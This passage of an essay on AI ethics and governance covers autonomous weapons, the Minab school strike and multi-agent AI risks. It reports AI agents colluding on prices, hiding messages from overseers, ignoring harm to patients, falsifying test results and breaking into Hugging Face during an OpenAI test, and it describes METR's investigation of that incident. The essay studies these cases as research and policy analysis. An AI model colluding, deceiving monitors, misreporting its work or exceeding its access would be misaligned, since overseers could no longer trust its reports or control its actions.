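The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019) that campaigners rely too heavily on the claim that the weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Better technology could make that claim false, and it gives no reason to protect soldiers. The dignity argument applies to everyone the weapons might kill, however well their sensors work. The Red Cross has taken a similar position. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds called life-and-death decisions by algorithm a "moral red line" and said that better technology could not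 fix the problem, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

Rosert and Sauer make a good case that the dignity argument would still hold as the technology improves. That is a reason to prefer the argument if it is sound, but it does not answer Birnbacher's doubts about whether it is. Sharkey's advice also seems safer for a campaign, because a delegate who is unpersuaded by the dignity argument may still worry about an accidental war.

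### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. People normally hold the maker or user of a machine responsible because that person could control it or at least predict its behaviour. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its later behaviour depends on experiences that neither the maker nor the user chose. Matthias concluded that it can be unfair to blame either of them, even when somebody has been harmed.

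In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it is unethical to use autonomous weapons, because a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and it does so because of what it has learned, not because of a malfunction. The programmers could not foresee what the aircraft would learn, and they may have warned that such an attack could happen. The commander ordered the mission but not this attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

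One reply is that the commander chose to use a weapon she could not predict and took responsibility for the risk, as an artillery officer does for shells that go astray. Sparrow considers this reply and thinks that holding her responsible becomes less fair the more the machine's behaviour depends on its own learning. But unpredictability can also count against the commander. If she knows that an aircraft might bomb people who surrender and sends it where people are likely to surrender, she seems at least reckless. The argument for a responsibility gap is most convincing when the weapon has passed every reasonable test and then fails in a way nobody had thought of.

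Hinds told NPR that under the laws of war the commander remains accountable, because a machine cannot be. This rule matters because it gives the commander a reason to be careful, but it does not fully answer Sparrow, who asks whether the person the law holds accountable deserves to be punished. The European ethics group raised the same worry in 2018 when it wrote about people who serve as "moral crumple zones".

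### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is supposed to prevent such gaps. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that it has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A missile that keeps flying towards a barracks after the soldiers inside have raised a white flag fails this condition, because its commander now has a reason to stop the attack and the missile cannot respond to that reason. The tracing condition requires that one can trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

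Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, so a simple autonomous gun that shoots down incoming missiles over an empty sea might meet both. A targeting chain could fail both even if an officer clicks "approve" on everything. Complete records are not enough for tracing, because they may only show that nobody along the way understood what the system could do.

Whether tracing can hold when nobody understands the whole chain depends on what understanding means. If it meant knowing how every component works, hardly any modern weapon would satisfy the tracing requirement. A pilot needs to know how her aircraft behaves and when it fails, but not how its chips work. A commander could in principle know the same things about a targeting chain, even if each of its programs were a black box to her.

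She cannot get it by asking the maker of each part how reliable that part is. Suppose that 1 percent of the entries in a target database are out of date, and that an automatic check and a human reviewer each catch 90 percent of those errors. Among 13,000 targets there would be 130 outdated entries. If the two checks are independent, the expected number that pass both is

130 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.3.

But if the program and the reviewer both look at the same old satellite image, both may miss all 130. The commander's estimate for the chain could then be wrong by a factor of 100, even if every supplier's figure was accurate in its own tests.

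For tracing to hold, someone therefore has to test the chain as a whole, for example by planting entries known to be wrong and counting how many reach the final list, and must have the authority to stop using the chain if too many do. This is difficult but possible when one army controls the chain, much harder when suppliers update their parts every few weeks, and perhaps impossible for a swarm whose behaviour depends on the enemy's machines. In that last case, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account would imply that nobody has meaningful control, and that the army should not use the system except, perhaps, where it can do little harm.

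### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that at least 120 children were killed. The Arms Control Association reports more than 170 deaths in total, mostly students. The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Video shows an American-made Tomahawk missile at that base on the same day, and Just Security notes that no country in the war other than the United States is known to have Tomahawks.

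On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry pointed to outdated targeting data. Israel said it had no role. Officials told The New York Times that the error was probably a human one of a kind common in war, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets.

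People Semafor spoke to also blamed humans. Satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance, and public information showed a school at the site. But a reviewer with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

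In September, officials involved in the internal review gave Bloomberg a somewhat different account, in which outdated images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. Erfan (2026) summarised this under the title *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which overstates the account, since over-reliance on AI is only one of the four factors. The March and September accounts may be compatible, because relying too heavily on a machine is a human error that people can make even when the machine works properly.

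Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This may well be true in the sense that Maven worked as designed, but it may still have helped an outdated label reach the officer without anyone checking it. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which supplied part of the chain, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

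The full findings were still unreleased on November 26, Newsweek reported. An officer from outside the command responsible for the war submitted a first version of the investigation in April, but the command kept it, and members of Congress had not seen it by July, according to KEYT. Three sources told CNN that military leaders had also not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). In October, DeCamp, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections and that the administration had still not admitted to the strike.

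The public therefore does not know whether software proposed the school as a target or only displayed an entry that people had chosen. It also does not know what the approving officer saw or how long the officer had to look at it. Most public accounts of the causes rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may have had an interest in blaming the software or the people who used it.

The command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. This could help a lot, because a public map is a separate source and would not repeat the military database's mistakes. Hudson criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm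 to civilians. Such a pause would resemble a stock market's circuit breaker.

Minab was above all a failure of safety, in which a great many children died. It also challenges the view that human approval is enough to respect dignity. If the officials' account is right, somebody considered whether to destroy a military building without anyone considering whether to kill the children in it. The killings would then be arbitrary under Asaro's first step, even though a person approved the strike. The secrecy afterwards may be a separate wrong on the relational view, because the families have a claim to learn why their children died.

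### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. After talks led by the Netherlands, they agreed in early September 2026 on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A review conference was due to follow in Geneva in November. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules.

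They did not succeed. According to NPR, Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines. At 4:30 a.m. on November 21, the delegates announced a compromise that gives them until 2028 to work out possible rules, which may or may not be binding. ABC News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate".

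The convention works by consensus, so one country can block what all the others want. Halfway through the conference, 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. They could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel landmines. But the treaty would not bind countries that refused to join, and those would probably include some developing the most advanced weapons.

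Even a strong treaty might not cover targeting chains like the one behind the Minab strike. Guterres and the seven countries were mainly concerned with machines that kill without human control. If a treaty covered only weapons that select and attack targets without human approval, an army could comply by having an officer approve each target on a list that software had drawn up, however little she knew about the target.

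## Teams of AI agents: evidence from 2025 and 2026

In a targeting chain, people still carry some of the information from one program to the next, but a team of AI agents can pass it along without them. The agents divide up a job, send each other instructions in ordinary language and combine the results. The person who asked for the work may see only the finished product. Researchers have measured some of the failures that occur between such agents, and an incident in July 2026 showed how hard such failures are to investigate afterwards.

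### How a team of agents works

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built a team of nine agents to write software. One agent, the coordinator, receives the task in English, looks through the existing files, splits the job into eight parts and writes instructions for the eight coding agents. Each agent has a queue of tasks and messages. When something arrives, the agent may read a file, run a program or write to another agent, and then waits for the next item. Work stops when every queue is empty or time runs out.

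All nine agents run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and whom they can contact. They do not share memories or reasoning, so information passes between them only through messages and files in the shared folder.

The memos help transparency because anyone with access can read them. Eisen, by contrast, had only prices to work from when he figured out the rules that set the fly book's price. But a memo doesn't show why an agent wrote it, so the inner layer of Campedelli's "two-layered black box" remains opaque. It also doesn't show what the agent noticed but left out.

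### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in two. Either rule works well when all drivers follow it. The hospital robots that collided at a crossing had the same kind of problem.

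Conflict, in the broad sense, occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one without being worse for another. One test has language models fish from a shared lake, graze animals on a common pasture or limit industrial pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all do. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. In another experiment, language models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

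Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it harms somebody else. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 percent in places where two stations competed.

The fly book case is hard to classify. Hammond and colleagues mention it in a footnote to their discussion of collusion, but it fits their definition of conflict better. The two programs did not enrich either seller, since hardly anyone would pay $23 million for a biology book, and both sellers would have been better off with a price someone might pay.

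The classification is useful because the three failures should respond differently to progress in AI. Agents that communicate better should miscoordinate less, but Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing a selfish or shared interest at other people's expense. In one study they describe, language models tried to hide messages in innocent-looking text. GPT-4 got its messages past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the older GPT-3.5. If that trend continues, reading the agents' memos will become a weaker safeguard.

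### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on collusion between language models. Two agents ran competing firms for 300 rounds. In each round, both agents set a price, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. Each agent also wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents had no coordinator and could not send each other messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest colluding, punishing a rival or avoiding price wars, and did not reveal that the rival was a machine.

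The market follows a standard formula. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, and each unit costs 1 to make, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, about 1.473, neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, about 1.925, the two firms together earn as much as possible. Putting these prices into the formula gives the following profits per round:

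| Prices | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.66, firm 2 stays at 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

A firm that undercuts a high-priced rival gains about 7.4 in that round. If the rival retaliates and both end up at the competitive price, the firm then earns about 11.5 less per round than if prices had stayed high, so a single round of price war costs it more than it gained from the cut. Two firms that understand this can keep prices high without agreeing to, and customers pay more as a result.

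The agents, which ran on GPT-4, behaved much like such firms. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version ended with an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other included a note that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the first version produced much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the first version still answered that a lower price sells more. A shop owner could therefore raise prices for a whole market by choosing one harmless-looking sentence over another.

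To find out why, Fish and colleagues read the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they reset the market to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the round again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This test, which could not be done on a human manager, is good evidence that the notes influence the price, and it makes these agents more transparent in one respect than the petrol stations' algorithms.

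The experiment simulates only two sellers and one product. Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with the newer model GPT-5.2, with noise, and when the two firms use different pricing agents. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found a weaker effect with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first version of the instructions, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the second version, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The wording of the instructions therefore affects prices with both models, but high prices are not inevitable.

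Garra also tested three remedies. The first added a warning to the agents' instructions that somebody was monitoring the market. The second secretly deducted a penalty from a firm's profit, which grew as the firm went on overcharging. The third added another seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level. The average prices at the end were:

| Remedy | First version of the instructions | Second version |
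|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 1.432 |
| Third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 |

With a third seller, the competitive price itself falls to about 1.38. Garra ran each combination only seven times, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the ranking is plausible because a penalty, unlike a warning, removes the incentive to overcharge. The agents' notes contain no clear sign that they had figured out the penalty, so it seems to have worked without their knowing about it.

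A real regulator would find the penalty harder to copy. Garra's program calculated it from the competitive price, which was known because the experimenter had written the demand formula. A regulator of petrol stations or hotels would have to estimate that price, and the firms would dispute the estimate. Using the third seller avoids this difficulty, but somebody has to own that seller and bear its losses.

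Companies that use pricing agents may find it hard to plead ignorance. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He thinks a company has no serious programme for obeying competition law if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. This demand is reasonable, but a company can meet it only in part. It can read its own agent's instructions and notes but not those of its rival's agent, and the high price depends on both.

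### Why a team missed patients that one agent would have caught

The pricing agents worked for different owners. Srinivasan and colleagues found that even agents on the same side could produce a more dangerous result than one agent working alone.

In the main task, the team of nine had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It could learn from 400 synthetic patient records. The researchers then tested the program on 100 other records, 28 of which described patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

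No program could do both. Catching 95 percent means treating at least 27 patients, which costs

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

per patient. A program that keeps to the budget can treat only 14 people, so it misses at least half the cases. The agents had to decide whether money or lives came first, and the researchers compared the team's decision with the one that the same model made alone.

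With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, or 16 to 17 more deaths among the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents had to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the gaps for the other models were between 12 and 17. A hospital that tested this model only as a single agent, or tested a team of its agents only on news articles, would not have discovered the problem with the team's sepsis program.

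Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists introduced in the 1960s to explain why a bystander is less likely to help when others are present. Each coder had a small part to finish. Fewer teams than single agents tested the complete program on real data, so fewer discovered that it was sending sick people home. When a team did find the problem, its agents were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

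The researchers tested this explanation statistically. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for a single agent than for a team. The difference shrank to about 4 points when they controlled for whether any agent in a run had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours account for 84 percent of the difference.

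That figure needs some caution because another language model judged what the agents had done by reading the transcripts, and it had access to the number of patients each program had missed. The researchers required it to support each judgment with a quotation, which reduces but does not remove the effect of hindsight. The explanation also worked less well for the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

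The remedies provide better evidence, because the researchers could change one thing about the team and leave the rest alone. Three remedies did not reliably close the gap: letting the agents chat as a group, having them review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points. Adding a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, raised the gain to about 32 points and gave the most consistent results.

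The most informative result is the difference between making one coder responsible for safety and making all eight responsible, since both sets of instructions mentioned safety equally plainly. If the teams had just failed to think about safety, telling all eight should have worked at least as well as telling one. Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands" concerns the same division of work, but she asked whom to blame after an accident, whereas here the division helps cause the accident.

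Srinivasan and colleagues point out that people often want agents to stay within their tasks, and that an agent that rewrites other people's files whenever it sees fit could also be dangerous. Agents should therefore not generally ignore the limits of their assignments. Appointing a safety lead avoids this dilemma by giving one agent wider authority, openly and in advance.

A similar remedy worked for teams of eleven or twelve agents that wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with predatory lending or getting around sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' score above the single agent's. The gaps were mostly smaller with newer models. All the models in the study are versions of Anthropic's Claude, and two of the four researchers work for Anthropic,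 so tests by other researchers on other models would be valuable.

These results also show a limit of recorders and logs. The draft standard for the ethical black box covers what a robot sensed, decided and did, but the most important failure in the sepsis teams was that nobody ran a particular test, and logs don't record omissions. Investigators can find an omission only if they know what should have happened, so the why-because method used in the story of Rose and her care robot starts by listing the events that should have occurred.

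A safety lead does not close the responsibility gap either. The lead is another copy of the same model, and it cannot compensate a patient's family or lose a licence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control would still require someone at the hospital to understand what the team can do and accept responsibility for using it.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense. OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets out the terms of that access in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

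Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had sent to each other, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

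Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if the average transcript were only a million words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 40 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and checked samples of the results.

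These readers made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, a reader did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second reader then suggested that the first had made the conduct sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it.

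A more basic problem was that the readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. METR noticed no case of a reader lying but was not confident that it would have. Hammond and colleagues had warned that many safety methods depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other, and having one copy of a model report on another is such a method. Readers running on a different company's model might have reduced this risk, though they could have made the same kinds of mistakes.

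The other 95 percent or so of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most informative kind of experiment, which is to change one condition and see whether the model acts differently. Fish and colleagues could do this with a pricing agent by resetting it, changing one sentence in its notes and seeing whether the price changed. METR could only read what the main model had written before it acted.

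At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained results that agents had deliberately falsified, so even the records were not entirely reliable. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and it could not rule out that it had missed less obvious ones. Winfield and Jirotka's recorder is meant to take data from a robot without affecting it. A recorder for AI agents also needs to prevent an agent from affecting its own record.

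OpenAI also had considerable influence over what the inquiry covered and what the public could read. It chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13, although it has said that related behaviour began in May and continued after July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions except where the report says so.

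Opinions differ on whether this counts as an independent investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) thanks OpenAI for the access and calls the inquiry "an excellent precedent". METR took no payment but used free computing credits that it values at about $400,000. The investigators saw transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, spoke to nine of its researchers and published findings that embarrassed the company. Without their work, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

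Critics reply that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent. The company under investigation chose the period, had to approve every question, could delete passages and will decide whether to invite the same people next time. METR partly concedes the last point in a footnote. It writes that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

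Both sides are partly right. The investigators' account of what the agents wrote and did seems trustworthy, since they worked from the raw transcripts and describe the weaknesses of their methods in unusual detail. But they could not determine whether OpenAI had been careless, because they had agreed not to look into that. METR itself had described a much larger kind of inquiry. According to The Decoder, it would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the causes, which might take weeks or months. Air accident investigators can do comparable work because the law entitles them to the wreckage and the recorders, whereas METR had access only for as long as OpenAI chose to give it.

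### A welfare score that nobody designed

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a possibility that bears more directly on dignity than safety failures such as break-ins and missed patients. The researchers, at Fraunhofer FOKUS in Berlin, developed two hypothetical scenarios to identify the risks of interacting agents before they occur. One concerns an electricity grid and includes volatile markets and tacit collusion. The other concerns social welfare and includes "implicit social scoring", in which agents could come to score people even though nobody designed a score. Darius and colleagues class this as emergent behaviour and connect it with research on how social norms form among AI agents.

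Suppose, for example, that a welfare office uses one agent to check documents, one to book appointments and one to look for fraud. The agents leave each other short notes. A woman misses her bus and hands in a form late, and the first agent writes "slow to respond". To use the office's time well, the booking agent gives her appointments that other people have turned down, often at short notice. She misses one. The fraud agent reads both notes and asks her for extra documents by a new deadline.

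After a year, the agents treat some people as reliable and others as difficult. No database contains a field called "score", and each agent has done something an efficient clerk might do. A programmer who inspected the three agents one at a time would probably approve them all.

Checking the notes for accuracy might make matters worse. Suppose that people without a note miss 10 percent of their deadlines, and that the short notice and extra demands raise this to 30 percent for people who have one. The office's own treatment of these people causes the whole difference, but an auditor who saw that they miss three times as many deadlines might conclude that the notes are an excellent predictor. As with the fly book, each step feeds the next, but here the process damages a person's reputation.

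The woman is worse off than OQ was with SCHUFA. OQ knew that a score existed, who had calculated it and whom to sue. The woman could ask every official at the office where she applied for her score, and they could all truthfully answer that she doesn't have one. She cannot engage in informed self-advocacy, in Kate Vredenburgh's sense, because the rule behind the office's decisions exists only in how the agents respond to each other's notes, and nobody at the office knows it.

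Several of the arguments about dignity apply here. The German Constitutional Court worried in its census judgment about personality profiles that citizens cannot control, and in this case the officials cannot control the profile either. The European ethics group objected that social scoring invents "different kinds of people", and dividing people into the reliable and the difficult does the same. On the relational view, the woman loses part of her standing to make claims, because she cannot dispute a judgment that nobody admits to having made.

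All of this would be true even if she lost no money. If the office still paid everyone the right amount on time, its safety record would be perfect, but some people would still spend the year proving themselves to machines that had marked them down for missing a bus. Ruth Macklin could reply that fairness and privacy explain what is wrong with this. They explain much of it, but a system that used only information the woman had freely provided, and treated everyone with the same history alike, would still sort people without giving them any chance to answer.

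It is harder to say who wrongs her. Arbitrary disregard, one of the signs of a violation in the German court's refined object formula, is hard to find here, because three agents trying to save time have no attitude towards her and the officials did not know. It seems better to hold the office responsible than to say that the system violates her dignity although nobody in particular does, which would be a responsibility gap for dignity instead of for physical harm. The office chose to let machines write notes about people who depend on it, and it could have read the notes.

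Clerks also gossip about difficult clients, and some make those clients wait. That doesn't excuse the agents, but they could be an improvement in one respect, because their notes, unlike gossip, leave a plain-language record that somebody could search. The office could compare how long people with and without a note wait for an appointment. It could also delete notes after a month, or test the system with two invented applicants who differ only in one late form. That test would reveal the hidden score even if the agents stopped writing notes and passed on their judgments in some other way.

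## Proposals to identify AI agents and record what they do

The welfare office could at least search its agents' notes, because it ran all three. When agents belong to different companies, nobody holds all the records, and a person harmed by the outcome may not know whose agent caused it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has worked with co-authors on ways to identify agents, record what they do and link each one to someone accountable for it. By late 2026 governments and standards bodies had taken up many of these ideas, but mostly in voluntary or unfinished form.

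### Identifiers, monitoring, logs and responsible people

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures, mainly for agents that a company runs for its customers. This company, called the deployer, can already see everything its agents receive and send.

The first measure is an agent identifier, which shows others that an AI agent is involved and perhaps which one. When an agent sends a request to a website, the identifier can be a line in the request's header. Designers have to decide which actions carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies one particular agent. A label that means "an AI agent sent this" is enough for a customer who wants to know whether she is dealing with a machine. A regulator who wants to stop an agent that runs financial scams needs more information, so the identifier can lead to an "agent card" that lists,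 for instance, the underlying model, the tools the agent may use, the goal its user gave it, and the companies that built and run it.

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and blocks or flags some of them. This works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit. It can also reveal patterns across several agents, such as prices that move together. Monitoring doesn't require storing a record of the actions, just as a messaging service can delete an abusive message without archiving conversations.

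Activity logs record what an agent received and did, so that people can investigate later. The logs can range from brief summaries to complete records, and Chan and colleagues think the level of detail should depend on the risk. They want more research on all three measures before any are made compulsory.

An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so a log that leads to an agent is of limited use if nobody answers for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a car's licence plate. The comparison also illustrates the paper's point that the identity need not be public, because passers-by can read the plate but normally cannot look up the owner.

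The same paper proposes certificates for an agent's properties, such as how it handles sensitive information, and "rollbacks" that undo an agent's actions. The reliability of a certificate depends on the organisation that issues it. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them, and one study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it did not certify.

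### A ticket to the wrong San José

Suppose that a traveller in New York asks her agent for a flight to San José for her sister's wedding, arriving by six on May 14 and costing no more than $700. The agent finds the wedding in her calendar, which gives the place as San José, Costa Rica. It writes to a ticket broker's agent, which writes to an airline's agent, which sells a ticket to San Jose, California. The airport codes are SJO for Costa Rica and SJC for California. To trace the error, the three logs need roughly these entries:

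| | Traveller's agent | Broker's agent | Airline's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The traveller lets it buy one ticket for up to $700 | The traveller's agent, on her behalf, lets it order one ticket for up to $700 | The broker's agent orders one ticket on the broker's account |
| Message received | "Flight to San José for my sister's wedding, there by six on the 14th" | "One adult, New York to San Jose, arriving by 6 p.m. on May 14" | "One adult, JFK to SJC, May 14" |
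| Message sent | "One adult, New York to San Jose, arriving by 6 p.m. on May 14" | "One adult, JFK to SJC, May 14" | Ticket from JFK to SJC, $412 |
| Time sent | 10:02:11 | 10:02:15 | 10:02:18 |
| Transaction number | 7F3A | 7F3A | 7F3A |

An investigator can work backwards from the ticket. The airline's agent sold what the broker's agent ordered. The broker's agent had received "San Jose" and turned it into SJC without asking which city was meant. The traveller's agent had seen "Costa Rica" in the calendar but left it out. Either agent could have prevented the mistake, the traveller's by naming the country or the broker's by asking.

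The delegation entries show that no agent exceeded its authority. They could also have prevented the mistake if the permission had been for "one ticket to Costa Rica" and had been sent with the order, because the airline's agent could then have refused to sell a ticket to California.

The times matter less here, because the order of the messages is clear without them. They would matter more if the traveller had cancelled. Suppose the broker's log puts her cancellation at 10:02:17, one second before the sale in the airline's log. If the two clocks might differ by two seconds, nobody can tell whether she cancelled in time.

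The shared transaction number lets an investigator find these three entries among millions. Companies normally each use their own numbers, and existing technology doesn't solve this. For example, OAuth, a widely used standard, lets people give a program limited access to an account through a digital token, without revealing their password. But Chan and colleagues point out that such a token works for one service and cannot link an agent's activity across several companies. The traveller's token for the broker would not appear in the airline's log. The token also would not link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, so if the broker's agent had used a sub-agent to look up the airport, the sub-agent would need the transaction number too.

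The consequences of a missing log depend on whose it is:

| Missing log | What investigators can still show | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's agent | The broker's agent received "San Jose" without a country | Whether the traveller or her agent left out the country, and what she had authorised |
| Broker's agent | "San Jose" left the traveller's agent, and SJC reached the airline | Whether the broker's agent guessed, consulted another agent or received a different message |
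| Airline's agent | The broker's agent ordered SJC, and the ticket is for SJC | Very little in this case, because the ticket survives |

The broker's log is the most important because it is the only one that shows "San Jose" coming in and SJC going out. If the companies used separate transaction numbers, it would also be the only place where the traveller's and airline's numbers appeared together. But the broker's agent made one of the mistakes, so the broker might be better off without a log. A rule that companies without logs must pay in cases of doubt would reverse that incentive.

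Even complete logs would not show why the broker's agent chose California. The agent could record a reason, but language models can make up plausible reasons after the fact. The logs also would not determine who has to pay. Chan and colleagues note that identifying the people behind an agent does not settle how to divide liability between them.

Real-time monitoring would probably have missed the mistake, because a $412 ticket for the right day breaks no obvious rule. A rollback would have helped the traveller most, since the broker could cancel the ticket and book another without anyone investigating. The drawback is moral hazard. If somebody else bears the cost of undoing mistakes, developers and users have less reason to prevent them.

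### What was binding by late 2026

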